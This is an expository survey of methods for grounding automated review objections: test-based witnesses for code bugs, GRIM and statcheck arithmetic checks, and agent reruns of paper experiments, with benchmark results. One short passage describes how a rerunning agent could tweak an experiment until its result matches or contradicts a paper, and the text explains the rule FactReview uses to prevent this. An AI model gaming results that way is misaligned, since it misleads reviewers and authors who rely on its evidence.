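Developers liked most of the comments that HalluJudge flagged. If Atlassian had used HalluJudge as a filter, it would have removed about 79 comments that developers disliked and 130 that they liked.

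This mismatch does not show that the 130 verdicts were wrong. Developers may click thumbs-up out of politeness or because a comment sounds right, and they may click thumbs-down on a true comment that they find trivial. The mismatch may also come from how HalluJudge defines hallucination. It is given only the diff, so a true claim about a function in another file can count as unsupported. Its instructions also treat a correct remark as a possible hallucination if it goes beyond the scope of the change, such as an unrelated security concern, though a developer might be grateful for it. HalluJudge measures whether a comment fits the change and the reactions measure whether somebody liked it, so neither establishes whether the objection is true.

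### Judging support in reviews of papers

In a paper, the reviewer also has to cite the right claim. A reviewer who doubts that a method works in every domain should point to the sentence containing that claim, not a nearby one about accuracy. *CLAIMCHECK* (Ou, Walden and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark, isolates this step. Machine-learning experts linked each weakness in reviews of NeurIPS 2023 and 2024 submissions to the claims it disputes, and labelled how valid and how objective the weakness was. Models then had to find the disputed claims themselves, label and sharpen the weaknesses, and verify the paper's claims with reasons. It is useful to keep the links separate from the validity labels, because a weakness can point to the right claim and still be invalid. Ou and colleagues considered plausible reviews easy to generate by then, but found it still hard to ensure that they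 were sound and tied to the paper's claims.

The most explicit rules for judging support come from Lu, Qu and Gurevych (2026), in *Judgment-Grounded Expansion for Peer Review Generation*. In their system a person supplies the verdict, such as "clarity is a weakness", and a language model writes the comment and finds support for it in the paper. A second model then gives the evidence one of five labels, in this order:

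- "NA" if the comment needs no evidence, as when it says that something is missing
- "hallucinated" if any part of the evidence is made up or misrepresents the paper
- "match" if the evidence resembles what a human reviewer cited for the same point
- "sufficient" if it differs from the human's evidence but is relevant, specific and adequate
- "insufficient" if it is vague, generic or irrelevant

The label "sufficient" keeps the judge from penalising a comment merely because the human reviewer chose a different passage. But whether evidence is "adequate" is still a matter of opinion. Two graduate students who had read the papers agreed with each other on 83% of the evidence checks, and the model agreed with each of them on 72%. Each percentage is based on only 35 to 43 comments.

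The model's prompt lists the verdict, the generated comment and a human-written review as inputs, but not the paper. If the model received nothing else, it had no direct way to tell whether a passage was made up. A program that searched the paper for the quoted words would do this better.

Lu and colleagues ran this check on comments from 12 models. Of the 1,104 first attempts that covered the right topic in enough detail to reach the evidence check, 679 (62%) passed it. The judging model then accepted the reasoning in 670 of those 679, so comments that failed at this stage almost always failed on evidence rather than reasoning. When the researchers told the models that their evidence was insufficient or hallucinated and asked for better, 158 of 388 new attempts (41%) passed, even though the judge was lenient.

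The exemption for missing content is necessary, because no passage can be quoted to show that a paper lacks a human evaluation. But it also lets a reviewer make such objections without any evidence. They can easily be false, and if the human evaluation is in an appendix, for instance, the author can refute the objection with a single quotation. A reviewer can at least report what it searched for, and ProReviewer's instructions let it treat several searches without a match as a sign that a topic is absent. However, a search for "human evaluation" would still miss a section called "User study".

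## How is an objection turned into a failing test?

Quoting a line of code shows that it exists, but the reader still has to work out whether it does any harm. With a failing test, the reader can run the code and see the harm. Most research on building such tests has used ordinary Python and Java software, so the reported success rates may not carry over to the code for scientific experiments.

### Building the test

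Websites built with Django, a Python web framework, can store short messages for their users, and a message can carry extra tags. In one version of Django, a message saved with an empty tag came back with `None`, Python's value for "nothing", and this caused an error on at least one website. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *REPROAGENT*, use this bug to show how their agent writes a test from a bug report. The work has five steps:

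1. Locate the fault. The code that saves a message contains the condition `if obj.extra_tags:`. Python treats an empty string as false, so the code skips the tag.
2. Find an input and a program state that reach the fault. The input here is a message with an empty tag. The test must also set up Django's configuration, then save the message and load it again, because the damage shows only after loading.
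3. State the oracle. The tag that comes out must equal the tag that went in.
4. Run the test.
5. Confirm that it fails for the claimed reason. The output should show that the tag was `None` when the test required an empty string.

Without the imports and the configuration, a shortened version of the agent's test looks like this:

```python
def test_empty_tag_survives():
    before = Message(10, "Saved", extra_tags="")
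    text = MessageEncoder().encode(before)
    after = MessageDecoder().decode(text)
    assert after.extra_tags == ""
```

The second step was easy here because the bug report named the input. A reviewer who has only read the line `if obj.extra_tags:` must work out which value makes the condition give the wrong result, then find an input that causes that value to reach the line. If every caller replaced empty tags first, no input would expose the fault, and the objection would be false in practice even though the line looks wrong.

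### Failing before the repair and passing after it

A stronger criterion requires the same test to fail on the buggy code and pass on the repaired code. The repaired code serves as the reference solution in Yao and colleagues' definition of a witness. *EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) also requires the failure on the buggy code to be clean, so a run that breaks for another reason, such as a missing library, doesn't count.

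The Django test meets this criterion. The repair changes the condition to `if obj.extra_tags is not None:`, which preserves the empty tag. A reviewer could also write the same test for a message created without any tag, and again assert that the loaded tag is an empty string. This test fails too, and its output looks just as convincing, but it would still fail after the repair because a message without a tag is supposed to hold `None`. Both tests fail before the repair, so the first half of the criterion is not enough to distinguish the good test from the bad one.

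A reviewer can usually show only that a test fails on the current code, not that it passes once the code is repaired, because reviews come before repairs. If the objection is false, there will never be a repair to test against. Researchers get around this by collecting bugs that developers have already fixed. They hide the fix from the agent and use it afterwards to score the test. Tao and colleagues also do this, but in use their system accepts any test that fails cleanly on the current code.

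### Failures that prove nothing

The test for the message without a tag has a wrong oracle. This is the hardest of the three common mistakes to notice, because the test runs properly and its output shows a real difference between what the code did and what the reviewer wanted.

A broken setup is easier to recognise. If the Django test omitted the configuration, it would stop with an error before reaching any code about messages. Many test tools report this as a failure, but the error would be about settings, not tags.

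The third mistake is a test whose result varies between runs, perhaps because it depends on timing, a network connection or random numbers. Such a test can appear to meet the stronger criterion by chance. If it fails in one run out of five whatever the code does, there is a 16% chance (0.2 × 0.8) that it fails before an irrelevant change and passes after it. Requiring three failures before the change and three passes after it reduces that chance to about 0.4%. Six runs take little time and computation when a test lasts a second, but a great deal when each run trains a model.

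### ReProAgent's three comparisons

ReProAgent, the system that wrote the Django test, tries to catch wrong oracles and broken setups without a repair. It works in four stages. The agent looks for the faulty code, reconstructs how the fault produces the symptom, plans the setup and assertions, and then writes and runs the test. If the test passes, the agent revises it. If it fails, the agent compares three things in pairs:

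- The report and the test. Does the test exercise the function that the report complains about, under the same conditions, and does it assert the right behaviour?
- The test and the execution result. Did the test fail because of its assertion, or because of a syntax error, a missing library or a bad configuration?
- The execution result and the report. Do the error message, the type of error and the general pattern match what the user described?

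The agent accepts the test only if all three comparisons succeed. Otherwise it tries again, up to 20 times. Successful cases needed 1.29 rounds of feedback on average.

The first comparison should catch the test for a message without a tag, because the report is about an empty tag. However, ReProAgent starts from reports by people who saw something go wrong. When a language-model reviewer writes both the objection and the test, the two can match perfectly and still be based on the same misreading of the code.

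Zhang, Zheng and colleagues tested ReProAgent on SWT-Bench, a collection of real bug reports from Python projects, each paired with the developers' fix. Using the small model GPT-5-mini, ReProAgent wrote a test that failed before the fix and passed after it for 303 of 431 bugs (70.3%) in the manually checked part. The general coding agent OpenHands reached 62.4% with the same model. In a smaller, unchecked part, ReProAgent succeeded on 58.4% and OpenHands on 38.0%. ReProAgent cost $0.14 per bug.

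It is unclear whether the three comparisons are the reason, because no experiment removed them alone. When the researchers removed both the comparisons and the repeated attempts, success with another model, Qwen3-Coder, fell from 60.1% to 22.9% on the checked bugs. But an agent that gets only one attempt would do much worse even with the comparisons.

A valid test doesn't confirm everything a reviewer says about a bug. Of the 303 successful tests, 158 were for bugs that ReProAgent had located in the wrong place. A test like the one for Django checks the program's output for a given input, so it can be right even if the agent identifies the wrong function as the cause. Such a test proves the symptom, but the explanation needs to be checked separately.

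### Substitutes for the missing repair

If no repair exists, a model can write one. *DPIAgent* (2026) describes a system that rewrites the bug report in five styles and produces six tests, one from each rewrite and one from the original. A separate agent writes three possible repairs. The system discards tests that don't go from failing to passing under at least one repair, and ranks the rest by how many repairs make them pass. If two tests tie, it picks the one that runs more of the relevant code.

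This selection raised the success rate on the checked SWT-Bench bugs from 81.8% to 86.2% with GPT-5. LIBRO, an older system, reached 17.8% with GPT-4o. Much of DPIAgent's advantage comes from making the agent finish a written diagnosis before it gets the tools for editing tests. This requirement helped weaker models most. Compared with SWE-agent, which DPIAgent extends, success rose by 14.2 percentage points with GPT-5-mini but only 2.1 with Claude Opus 4.5.

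Invented repairs would be a weaker safeguard in code review than on SWT-Bench. Every bug in SWT-Bench is real, so a sensible repair exists and the agent has a fair chance of finding something close to it. Given a false objection, an agent may change correct code to match it. The test would then fail before the change and pass after it, which would seem to confirm the objection. DPIAgent also returns a test even when none of its six candidates works with any of the repairs. That makes sense on a benchmark, where a bad answer scores no worse than no answer, but a reviewer would do better to report that it has no working test.

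### WitnessGym: proving a bug whose location is known

*WITNESSGYM* (Qi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents build witnesses for bugs that have already been found. Its 1,300 cases come from six real Java projects. To make a case, a coding agent inserts a bug into code covered by one of the project's existing tests. That test must pass on the original project and fail on the altered one. The agent then rewrites the code around the bug, rerunning the test after each change to check that the bug is still there. Before the evaluation, the researchers remove the test's contents.

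The bugs belong to ten types in three families. Bugs in the first family break a rule of the programming interface, as when two objects count as equal but get different hash codes. In the second, a missing value reaches code that can't handle it. The third contains logic errors, such as a reversed condition, which appears in more than half of all cases (688). In one of these, a lookup that should run when a table has entries runs only when the table is empty. The researchers left out performance problems, whose effects are hard to observe reliably, and tests that depend on timing or a network.

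The inserted bugs look realistic, at least to language models. Two models compared inserted bugs with historical ones and picked the historical one 51.6% and 52.1% of the time, about as often as they would by guessing.

Each agent received a description of the bug type, its location and the command that would run the finished test, so it didn't have to find the bug or decide whether there was one. The agents had up to three attempts per case, with 30 minutes for each, and could change only test files. Qi and colleagues ran six pairings of agent and model on 900 of the cases. They ran every case once with and once without a list of the functions that the original test had called.

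| Agent and model | Success without the list | Success with the list | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 67.1% | 70.7% | 68.9% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.1% | 61.8% | 59.4% |
| OpenHands, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46.0% | 49.8% | 47.9% |
| OpenCode, GLM-4.7 | 44.2% | 47.6% | 45.9% |
| OpenHands, Devstral-2-123B | 30.2% | 33.8% | 32.0% |
| OpenCode, Qwen3-Coder-480B | 17.1% | 19.3% | 18.2% |

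A list of the functions that run before the bug appears helped every agent, but only by 2 to 5 percentage points. The agent still has to work out the input, the state of the objects and the assertion.

In a balanced set of 500 cases, with the list supplied, the six agents together succeeded on 48.5% of broken interface rules, 48.8% of missing values and 48.1% of logic errors. These rates hardly support Qi and colleagues' conclusion that logic errors and missing values are generally harder to demonstrate than broken interface rules. Individual agents did show differences between bug types. Codex succeeded on 78% of the missing-value bugs and 70% of the logic errors, while OpenHands with DeepSeek-V3.2 did better on logic errors (55%) than on missing values (43%). Each group had only 100 to 250 cases, so some of these gaps could be chance.

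Success depended much more clearly on the amount of code involved. Qi and colleagues measured this on 400 cases with a reversed condition. With the list supplied, Codex's success rate fell from 80% when the original test ran through at most 40 functions to 52% when it ran through 121 to 150. Claude Code's fell from 76% to 40%. A longer path to the bug requires an agent to create more objects and satisfy more intermediate conditions.

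Rewriting the surrounding code also made the task harder. Codex's success fell from 80% after one rewriting step to 59% after ten, and Claude Code's fell from 72% to 51%. Some steps only add helper functions or pass values through extra containers. Another limits the bug to rare inputs, which makes the bug harder to trigger and the code harder to read. The experiment compared fixed sequences of steps, so it doesn't show how much each kind of step contributed.

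As a guide to code review, these figures could be too low because newer models exist, or too high because a reviewer normally has to find the bug first. They could also be too high because Qi and colleagues describe no check that the agents' tests pass on the original, bug-free code, so a test with a wrong oracle might have counted as a success. The benchmark contains no false reports, so it can't be used to measure how often an agent would produce a convincing failure for a bug that isn't there. The best agent failed on 31% of real bugs even though it knew their location, so a reviewer that dropped every objection without a failing test would lose many true objections in order to gain precision.

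### Which human review comments became tests

WitnessGym and SWT-Bench contain only flaws that a test can expose, but human reviewers also raise many others. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, took 1,313 human-written comments on 671 proposed changes to Python projects and tried to turn each into a test.

Some comments are easy to turn into tests. A library for writing Telegram bots had a function that checks whether a keyboard layout is a proper grid. A reviewer pointed out that the function looks inside the first row before confirming it is a row, so calling it with `[1]` would crash it. The comment already includes the input and the correct output is obvious, so the test calls the function with `[1]` and requires it to return `False`.

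Most comments didn't get this far.

| Stage | Comments left | Share of the original comments |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | 1,313 | 100% |
| Judged specific and checkable | 595 | 45% |
| Has a test that fails before the repair and passes after it | 481 | 37% |
| A coding agent satisfied the test using only the comment | 234 | 18% |
| The test runs the code | 42 | 3% |

A language model first removed questions, acknowledgements and praise, along with concerns that no test could reliably confirm, and this step eliminated the most comments. Another 114 were dropped because the model failed to write a suitable test in three attempts, even though it could see the repaired code, which reviewers cannot.

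The last big drop, from 481 to 234, has more to do with the benchmark's design. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues use the tests to grade automated reviewers. A coding agent revises the change according to the reviewer's comments, and the reviewer scores if the test then passes. This is fair only if the agent can succeed when given the original human comment, so the researchers discarded every case where it couldn't. In those cases, the comment may have been too vague, the agent too weak, or the test too specific. The 37% figure is more relevant to a reviewer who only wants to prove an objection.

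But 192 of the 234 surviving tests are not witnesses, because they inspect the source text or structure of the code under review instead of running it to check its behaviour. In one case, a reviewer wanted a database field with a 200-character limit to become a `TextField`, which has no such limit. The test checks whether the word `TextField` appears in the source. Claude Code had raised the same problem but suggested a limit of 400 characters, and the revised code failed the test. That may be the right result, since a higher limit only postpones the problem. But any other way of removing the limit would fail too. A test that tried to store a 1,000-character value would check the actual complaint.

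The test therefore failed before the official repair and passed after it, but it encodes one person's solution. Two of the researchers checked 50 tests against the original comments and agreed with each other on 84% of them. They disagreed about tests that covered only part of a comment or were too closely tied to one implementation. The 84% measures their agreement, not the share of tests that were faithful to the comments.

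The four automated reviewers in the study each passed between 20% and 32% of the tests, and together they passed 41.5%. Their other comments could still be right. The researchers read 92 of the comments and judged 77 to be useful, and the automated reviewers often raised valid points that the human reviewers hadn't.

### Training a model to write tests

Tao and colleagues asked whether a small model can learn to write better tests, and whether better tests help another agent repair code. Their system, ExecCritic, uses separate agents to write the test and repair the code, because an agent that does both can make the same mistake twice. If it overlooks empty lists, for example, it will leave them out of both the repair and the test. In ExecCritic, the test writer isn't shown the repair, and the repairing agent can't change the test.

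In one example, a proposed repair to Django checked the type of a value only if Python treated the value as true. An empty list counts as false, so the repair did not check its type. The independently written test supplied an empty list and failed because the code did not raise an error. The repairing agent then changed the condition, and the test passed.

The researchers trained Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, in two stages. It first imitated 5,000 examples of test writing by a stronger model. It then practised on its own, with rewards that depended on what happened when its tests ran. A test that failed on the buggy code and passed on the official repair earned a reward of at least 0.2. To earn more, it also had to judge other proposed repairs correctly, as measured by their balanced accuracy:

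balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of correct repairs that pass + share of wrong repairs that fail)

The training gave a reward of 0.5 for a balanced accuracy of at least 0.8, and 1 for a perfect score. This scoring discourages tests like the one that searches for `TextField`, which rejects correct repairs that look different from the official one. Tests that failed to separate the buggy code from the official repair received no reward, and submitting no valid test brought a penalty of 0.2. The training also halved the reward for tests that took many more steps than necessary.

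Tao and colleagues then measured how often the model's tests met the stronger criterion on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from Python projects. The rate rose from 22.2% to 39.6% after imitation and to 62.2% after practice. GPT-5.6-sol reached 87.8% without this training. Although the trained model had practised only on Python, it did about as well on Rust (66.7%) and C++ (58.3%). It reached only 26.1% on C and 2.4% on Java.

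The effect on repairs depended on who had written the test. The table gives the share of bugs that the repairing agent resolved.

| Source of the test | Untrained repairing agent | Trained repairing agent |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Qwen before training | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Qwen after training | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| The benchmark's own hidden tests | 69.4% | 77.6% |

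Repairs were worse with tests from the untrained model than with no tests, even though every test the repairing agent received had failed cleanly on the buggy code. The agent could submit a repair that still failed the test if it thought the test was wrong, but this option didn't prevent the worse results. A clean failure evidently isn't enough to make a weak model's test trustworthy.

With both agents trained, the system resolved 72.6% of the bugs, 11.4 percentage points more than the untrained repairing agent alone. Most of that gain came from training the repairing agent, which reached 68.3% without a test. The tests added the remaining 4.3 points but took extra computing time to write and run.

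Even good tests from ExecCritic helped little when a task required several changes in behaviour. With GPT-5.6 in both roles, they raised the share of resolved bugs from 81.5% to 85.7% on SWE-bench Verified, but only from 61.6% to 62.3% on the harder SWE-bench Pro, where the benchmark's own tests raised it to 73.4%. ExecCritic writes its tests for one behaviour at a time, and a typical SWE-bench Pro task has three official tests that must go from failing to passing, compared with one in SWE-bench Verified. Tao and colleagues think this may explain the difference, though the two sets also differ in other ways. If they are right, a reviewer who objects that a change is wrong in three ways needs a separate test for each.

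## How can a reviewer rerun an experiment or recompute its results?

A reviewer can support an objection about how code behaves with a failing test. Objections to an experiment are often about a number, such as a mean, a p-value or an accuracy, and the reviewer can check them by recalculating the number. Sometimes the paper contains enough information to do this. Otherwise the reviewer has to run the authors' code, which takes longer and often fails.

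### Means that cannot exist

Some published numbers are arithmetically impossible, and a reviewer can show this with a calculator. *The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) describes one check, Granularity-Related Inconsistency of Means, which applies to averages of whole numbers, such as answers on a scale from 1 to 7. Whole numbers add up to a whole number, so the mean must equal a whole number divided by the number of participants.

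In one of their invented examples, 52 people answer such a question and the paper reports a mean of 6.28. The check takes three steps:

1. Multiply the mean by the number of participants: 6.28 × 52 = 326.56.
2. Take the whole numbers on either side, 326 and 327. No other total could give a mean closer to 6.28.
3. Divide each total by 52 and round to two decimals. The results are 6.27 and 6.29.

No set of 52 whole-number answers has a mean that rounds to 6.28. Either the mean or the number of participants is wrong, or the answers weren't single whole numbers.

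For means with two decimals, the test works only below 100 participants, because groups of 100 or more can produce every two-digit ending. It also gets weaker as the group approaches that size. With 75 participants, 75 of the 100 possible endings can occur, so a mistyped mean has a 75% chance of passing. For percentages with one decimal, the test works for groups of up to 1,000. For example, 29.1% of 847 people is impossible, because 246 people are 29.0% and 247 are 29.2%.

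The same arithmetic applies to a classifier's accuracy. On a test set of 200 examples, accuracy moves in steps of 0.5 points, so a single run can't score 91.3%. An average over five runs can, because it moves in steps of 0.1 points. A reviewer who overlooked the words "averaged over five runs" would raise a false objection even if their arithmetic was correct.

Brown and Heathers made a mistake of this kind. They examined 260 psychology articles, found 71 with numbers they could test, and identified at least one apparently impossible value in 36 of those. They requested the data for the 21 most serious cases. In nine cases they received the data or enough detail to check, and all nine articles contained at least one reporting error. But in one of the nine, some of the means they had flagged were correct. Brown and Heathers had mistaken an average of several questions for the average of a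 single question.

Most of the real errors had ordinary causes. Some authors had excluded participants from the analysis but not from the reported count, some had missing answers, and one had selected the wrong cells in a spreadsheet. A reviewer should therefore object that the mean and the sample size are inconsistent, without claiming to know which is wrong or why.

### statcheck and its wrong flags

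A reviewer can check a significance test in a similar way, because the p-value can be calculated from the test statistic and its degrees of freedom (roughly, the amount of independent data behind it). statcheck, an R package by Epskamp and Nuijten, finds such results in an article, recalculates each p-value and flags any that differ from the reported value.

In one of the made-up examples in Böschen's (2024) *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, the reported result is "F(1,23)=4.5, p=.23", and statcheck calculates a p-value of .045. It flags an inconsistency, and also a decision error because the two p-values fall on opposite sides of the usual .05 threshold for significance. According to the package's manual, *What statcheck Can and Cannot Do*, the p-value may be right and the mistake may be in the test statistic or the degrees of freedom.

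statcheck also flags some correct results. For "t(12)=2.3", the ordinary two-sided p-value is .040. A researcher who ran three tests might multiply this by three to allow for the extra chances of a false positive (the Bonferroni correction) and report .12. statcheck would flag it. A researcher who had predicted an effect in the opposite direction could correctly report .98, and statcheck would flag that as well. Schmidt (2016) pointed out the reverse problem, which is that a paper that should have corrected its p-values but didn't will pass.

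The developers compared statcheck with manual checks in *The validity of the tool "statcheck" in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017). Depending on the settings and assumptions, it caught 85.3% to 100% of the inconsistent results and passed 96.0% to 100% of the consistent ones. A commenter on Nuijten's blog post *statcheck a spellchecker for statistics* (2018), apparently a reader, counted 29 hits, 19 false alarms and 5 misses in the same sample. Catching 29 of 34 inconsistent results is 85.3%, so the count probably reflects the assumptions least favourable to statcheck. By that count, 19 of its 48 flags (40%) were wrong, even though it flagged at most 4% of the consistent results.

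The developers also found that corrected p-values were more common in psychology than they had first estimated, but they concluded that these corrections don't explain the large number of inconsistencies statcheck had found in the field. Critics remained unconvinced, and Böschen cites Schmidt's recalculation from the same study, which found that statcheck caught only 52% of errors.

All these rates probably overstate how well statcheck would perform as a reviewer, because its website states its accuracy only for results that the program manages to extract. Böschen tested statcheck on 187 invented strings and found that it missed results with a semicolon instead of a comma, or with the degrees of freedom in square brackets. It also treated other statistics as chi-square tests. For example, given "R2(12)=.3, p<.05", which might describe how well a model fits, it calculated a p-value of 1 and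 flagged an error. Böschen chose the strings to expose weaknesses, so they don't show how often such failures happen in real articles.

A language-model reviewer could help with the reading. Böschen thinks language models show promise for extracting results reported in varied styles, although they can't replace a knowledgeable reader. A model might also detect a footnote that mentions a Bonferroni correction. A short script is better for the calculation, and the paper's author can run it to check the objection.

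### How FactReview reruns an experiment

Most machine-learning scores depend on a trained model and thousands of test examples, so a reviewer can't recompute them from the paper. FactReview, which Yue and colleagues first posted in April 2026, runs the authors' code instead. Its procedure has seven steps:

1. A language model lists the claims that someone could check separately, and the system confirms that the source text of each one appears in the paper. The model also marks the claims that support the main contribution.
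2. For each claim that needs a run, an agent writes a plan. This contains candidate commands from the repository, the value in the paper, and the type of run (evaluating a finished model, analysing data or training a model).
3. The user sees the plans with their estimated cost and approves them. The system trains a model only for a central claim, and only if the training fits the budget.
4. A second agent works out the full command and runs it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The sandbox has 16 processor cores and one A100 graphics card, and the system logs everything that happens there.
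5. If the run fails, the agent reads the log, repairs the cause and tries again, with at most three rounds of repair.
6. The system checks that the run tested what the paper claimed.
7. Only then does it compare the new number with the published one.

The repairs in step 5 may change library versions, file paths, the working directory and the arguments of the launch command. They must not change the model, the data or the evaluation. Each repair must respond to a failure that occurred, and a disappointing result doesn't count. Without this rule, an agent could keep adjusting the experiment until its result agreed with the paper or contradicted it.

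Small repairs also succeeded more often than rewrites in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which studied agents that rerun published code. Agents that found the cause of a problem and fixed it directly succeeded in 95.2% of 269 cases, while those that abandoned the original code and wrote their own succeeded in 67.8% of 59. The gap was about the same (96% against 68%) on the 26 tasks where agents tried both approaches, so it probably isn't explained by agents rewriting more often on hard tasks.

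The rule in step 6 is the one mentioned in the leakage example, written as an equation:

(dataset, metric, model) in the run = (dataset, metric, model) in the claim

"Dataset" includes the split, such as validation or test, and "metric" includes how the code computes it. Suppose a paper claims 84.2% accuracy for its large model on the test set. Getting 79% with the small model, or with the large model on the validation set, is not evidence against the claim.

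The equation has no term for the random seed, the library versions or the training settings, and a launch argument can change some of these. For instance, a smaller batch size may stop the graphics card from running out of memory but also change how the model learns. FactReview records the file changes for every repair, and readers should check them before relying on the result.

### How often a run yields evidence

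Only 28 of the 300 papers in Yue and colleagues' evaluation came with code. The number that produced usable evidence was much smaller.

| Stage | Papers left | Papers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Code repository available | 28 | |
| Required files available and environment working | 19 | 9 |
| At least one experiment completed | 14 | 5 |
| The metric in the claim recovered | 11 | 3 |
| Run matched the claim | 8 | 3 |

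The last row shows why the matching rule is needed. For three papers, the code ran and produced a value for the right metric, but under different conditions from those in the claim. A less careful reviewer would have compared that value with the claimed one anyway.

Repairs raised the number of runs that gave valid evidence from 24 to 36, out of the 56 that the agents had planned for the 28 papers. The first round of repair added seven, the second four and the third one. All 36 came from the same eight papers, so the other 20 papers with code yielded no valid evidence. The most common obstacle was missing files or other resources, which affected 11 papers, and debugging can't supply an unreleased dataset.

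The time limit probably mattered too. Reviewers had 60 minutes per paper, including execution, which rules out most training. A reviewer with a day and several graphics cards might do better.

Model calls cost an average of $3.20 per paper across all 300 papers. For the 14 papers with a completed experiment, the whole review cost an average of $14.40, including $10.30 for computing time. Only eight of those 14 produced valid evidence, so the cost per successful paper was at least $25, not counting spending on papers where no experiment finished. That is still little compared with the cost of a researcher's time, but the reviews produced valid execution evidence for fewer than 3% of the papers.

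### Two instructions with the same result

Yue and colleagues describe a case in which FactReview checked a paper about a program that generates 3D city scenes from written instructions. FactReview extracted 116 claims from the paper and planned seven experiments, but only one completed at first. The agent then fixed incompatible libraries and a wrong launch directory, and after two rounds of repair, three of the seven had completed.

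In one test, the agent checked whether the written instruction controls how the scene looks. It kept the objects and the random seed fixed and ran the program twice, first with "university campus" and then with "industrial district". Both runs produced textures, but the program had sent identical descriptions to the renderer, the component that draws the scene, so changing the instruction had made no difference at that stage.

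This is strong evidence because it needs no published number for comparison. As with the shuffled test labels in the leakage example, the oracle is a general rule, here that different instructions should lead to different descriptions. The code had already suggested the problem, since it picks the description from a predefined list. The run showed that two quite different instructions can get the same entry, but not that every instruction does.

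FactReview labelled the claim "Questioned", which it uses when the authors' reply could resolve the doubt. It uses "Flawed" only for problems that no reasonable explanation would remove. The general coding agent Codex also questioned the claim, while a language model called once accepted it.

Another objection to the same paper didn't require running anything. The authors credited one module with the largest contribution to image quality, which they measured with FID, a score that compares generated images with real ones (lower is better). In their results, removing that module raised FID by 4.49, but removing the texture enhancement raised it by 15.38.

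The agent also reran the FID evaluation twice and got 392.46 and 390.18, where the paper reports 368.72. It checked the reference images and the configuration but found no explanation. FactReview labelled this claim "Questioned" as well, which is supported by the fact that the two reruns differ by about 2 points while both are more than 21 points above the reported value.

### Why a numerical gap is not yet a flaw

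Training a model involves random choices, such as its starting weights and the order of the examples. The random seed fixes these choices, and a different seed usually gives a slightly different score.

Suppose a paper reports an accuracy of 84.2%, averaged over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. A reviewer reruns the code once with a new seed and gets 83.1%, which is 1.1 points, or 2.75 standard deviations, below the reported mean. If the mean and standard deviation were exact, chance would produce a gap this large only about 0.6% of the time, so the reviewer might be inclined to object.

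But five runs give only rough estimates of both. The reviewer should divide the gap by the standard error of the difference between one new run and the mean of five:

standard error = 0.4 × √(1 + 1/5) ≈ 0.44

t = (84.2 − 83.1) / 0.44 ≈ 2.5

Under the square root, the 1 accounts for the variation of the new run and the 1/5 for the uncertainty of the published mean. Five runs leave four degrees of freedom, for which the usual two-sided 5% threshold is 2.78. The result falls short of that threshold, with a p-value of about .07. By the same calculation, the authors could expect a sixth run of their own to land between about 83.0% and 85.4%.

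That doesn't show that the paper's reported score is correct. A reviewer who had decided in advance to test only for lower scores could use a one-sided threshold of 2.13, and the t-statistic for the gap would exceed it. Another rerun would be more useful than arguing about thresholds. If two reruns averaged 83.1%, the standard error would fall to 0.33 and t would rise to 3.3, which exceeds both thresholds.

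The reviewer must also know what the 0.4 means, because some authors write "84.2 ± 0.4" without explaining the second number. If it is the standard error of the mean, the standard deviation is about 0.9 and t drops to 1.1. A reviewer who checks many claims will also see some large gaps by chance. Among 36 correct results, a 5% threshold would wrongly flag about two.

The same calculation applies to the two FID reruns. They averaged 391.3, which is 22.6 above the published value, and differed from each other by only 2.3. If the published value came from a single run with similar variation, t is about 11. This falls short of the threshold of 12.7 for one degree of freedom, which is all that two runs leave. The threshold is so high because two runs give a poor estimate of how much results vary between runs.

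Even a gap that chance can't explain may have an innocent cause. The reviewer may be using a different library version or graphics card, the dataset may have changed since publication, or the instructions may omit a setting. Running more seeds won't reveal these differences, because they shift every rerun in the same direction. Alternatively, the authors may have published their best run, or the paper may be wrong.

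If the authors released their weights, the reviewer can evaluate the same trained model, so the training seed can't be responsible for a gap between the reviewer's result and the reported one. The authors' logs are even more useful. FactReview records whether a discrepancy already appears in the released data or logs, because in that case the reviewer's computer can't have caused it.

If a paper reports no variation, FactReview's plan must specify repeated runs or other checks. Without enough information about variation, the system treats a gap as a reason to ask the authors a question, not as a demonstrated error.

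### How well agents reproduce papers

A failed rerun counts against a paper only if the agent running it would probably have succeeded on a sound paper. In 2026 benchmarks, the best agent's success rate ranges from 15% to 100%, depending on what the authors released and how carefully the benchmark's creators selected the papers.

The highest scores come from CORE-Bench, which Nadgir and colleagues revised. The agent receives a paper's code, data and README file, and must get the code running and answer questions about the output. All the papers come from a website that packages code so that it runs, and the benchmark's original creators had confirmed that the results were reproducible. On the revised version, the best agent (using Claude Opus 4.6) solved all 39 tasks. On 19 further tasks, mostly from physics and engineering, the best agents also scored 100%.

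In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on less tidy material from 54 papers. They removed titles and names but left problems such as missing packages and file paths that work only on the author's computer. They kept a result only if it came out the same in three manual runs, and added ten tasks that are impossible because data or code are missing. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 solved 93.4% of the 221 tasks. Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex solved 62.1% and produced no answer for 17.8%.

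Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) come closest to a reviewer's situation in *RECLAIM*. They selected 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, without requiring that the code work. For each paper, they chose one central result and set a tolerance and a limit on computing time. A language model then traced the number each agent reported back to the run that produced it, and gave no credit for numbers copied from the paper.

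| Benchmark | What the agent receives | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench v1.1 | Code and data already shown to work | 100% of 39 tasks |
| SocSci-Repro-Bench (Alizadeh and colleagues) | Code and data, nearly all shown to work | 93.4% of 221 tasks |
| RECLAIM | Code, data and weights | 41% of 34 papers |
| RECLAIM | Code and data, no weights | 27% of 33 papers |
| RECLAIM | Data only | 15% of 33 papers |

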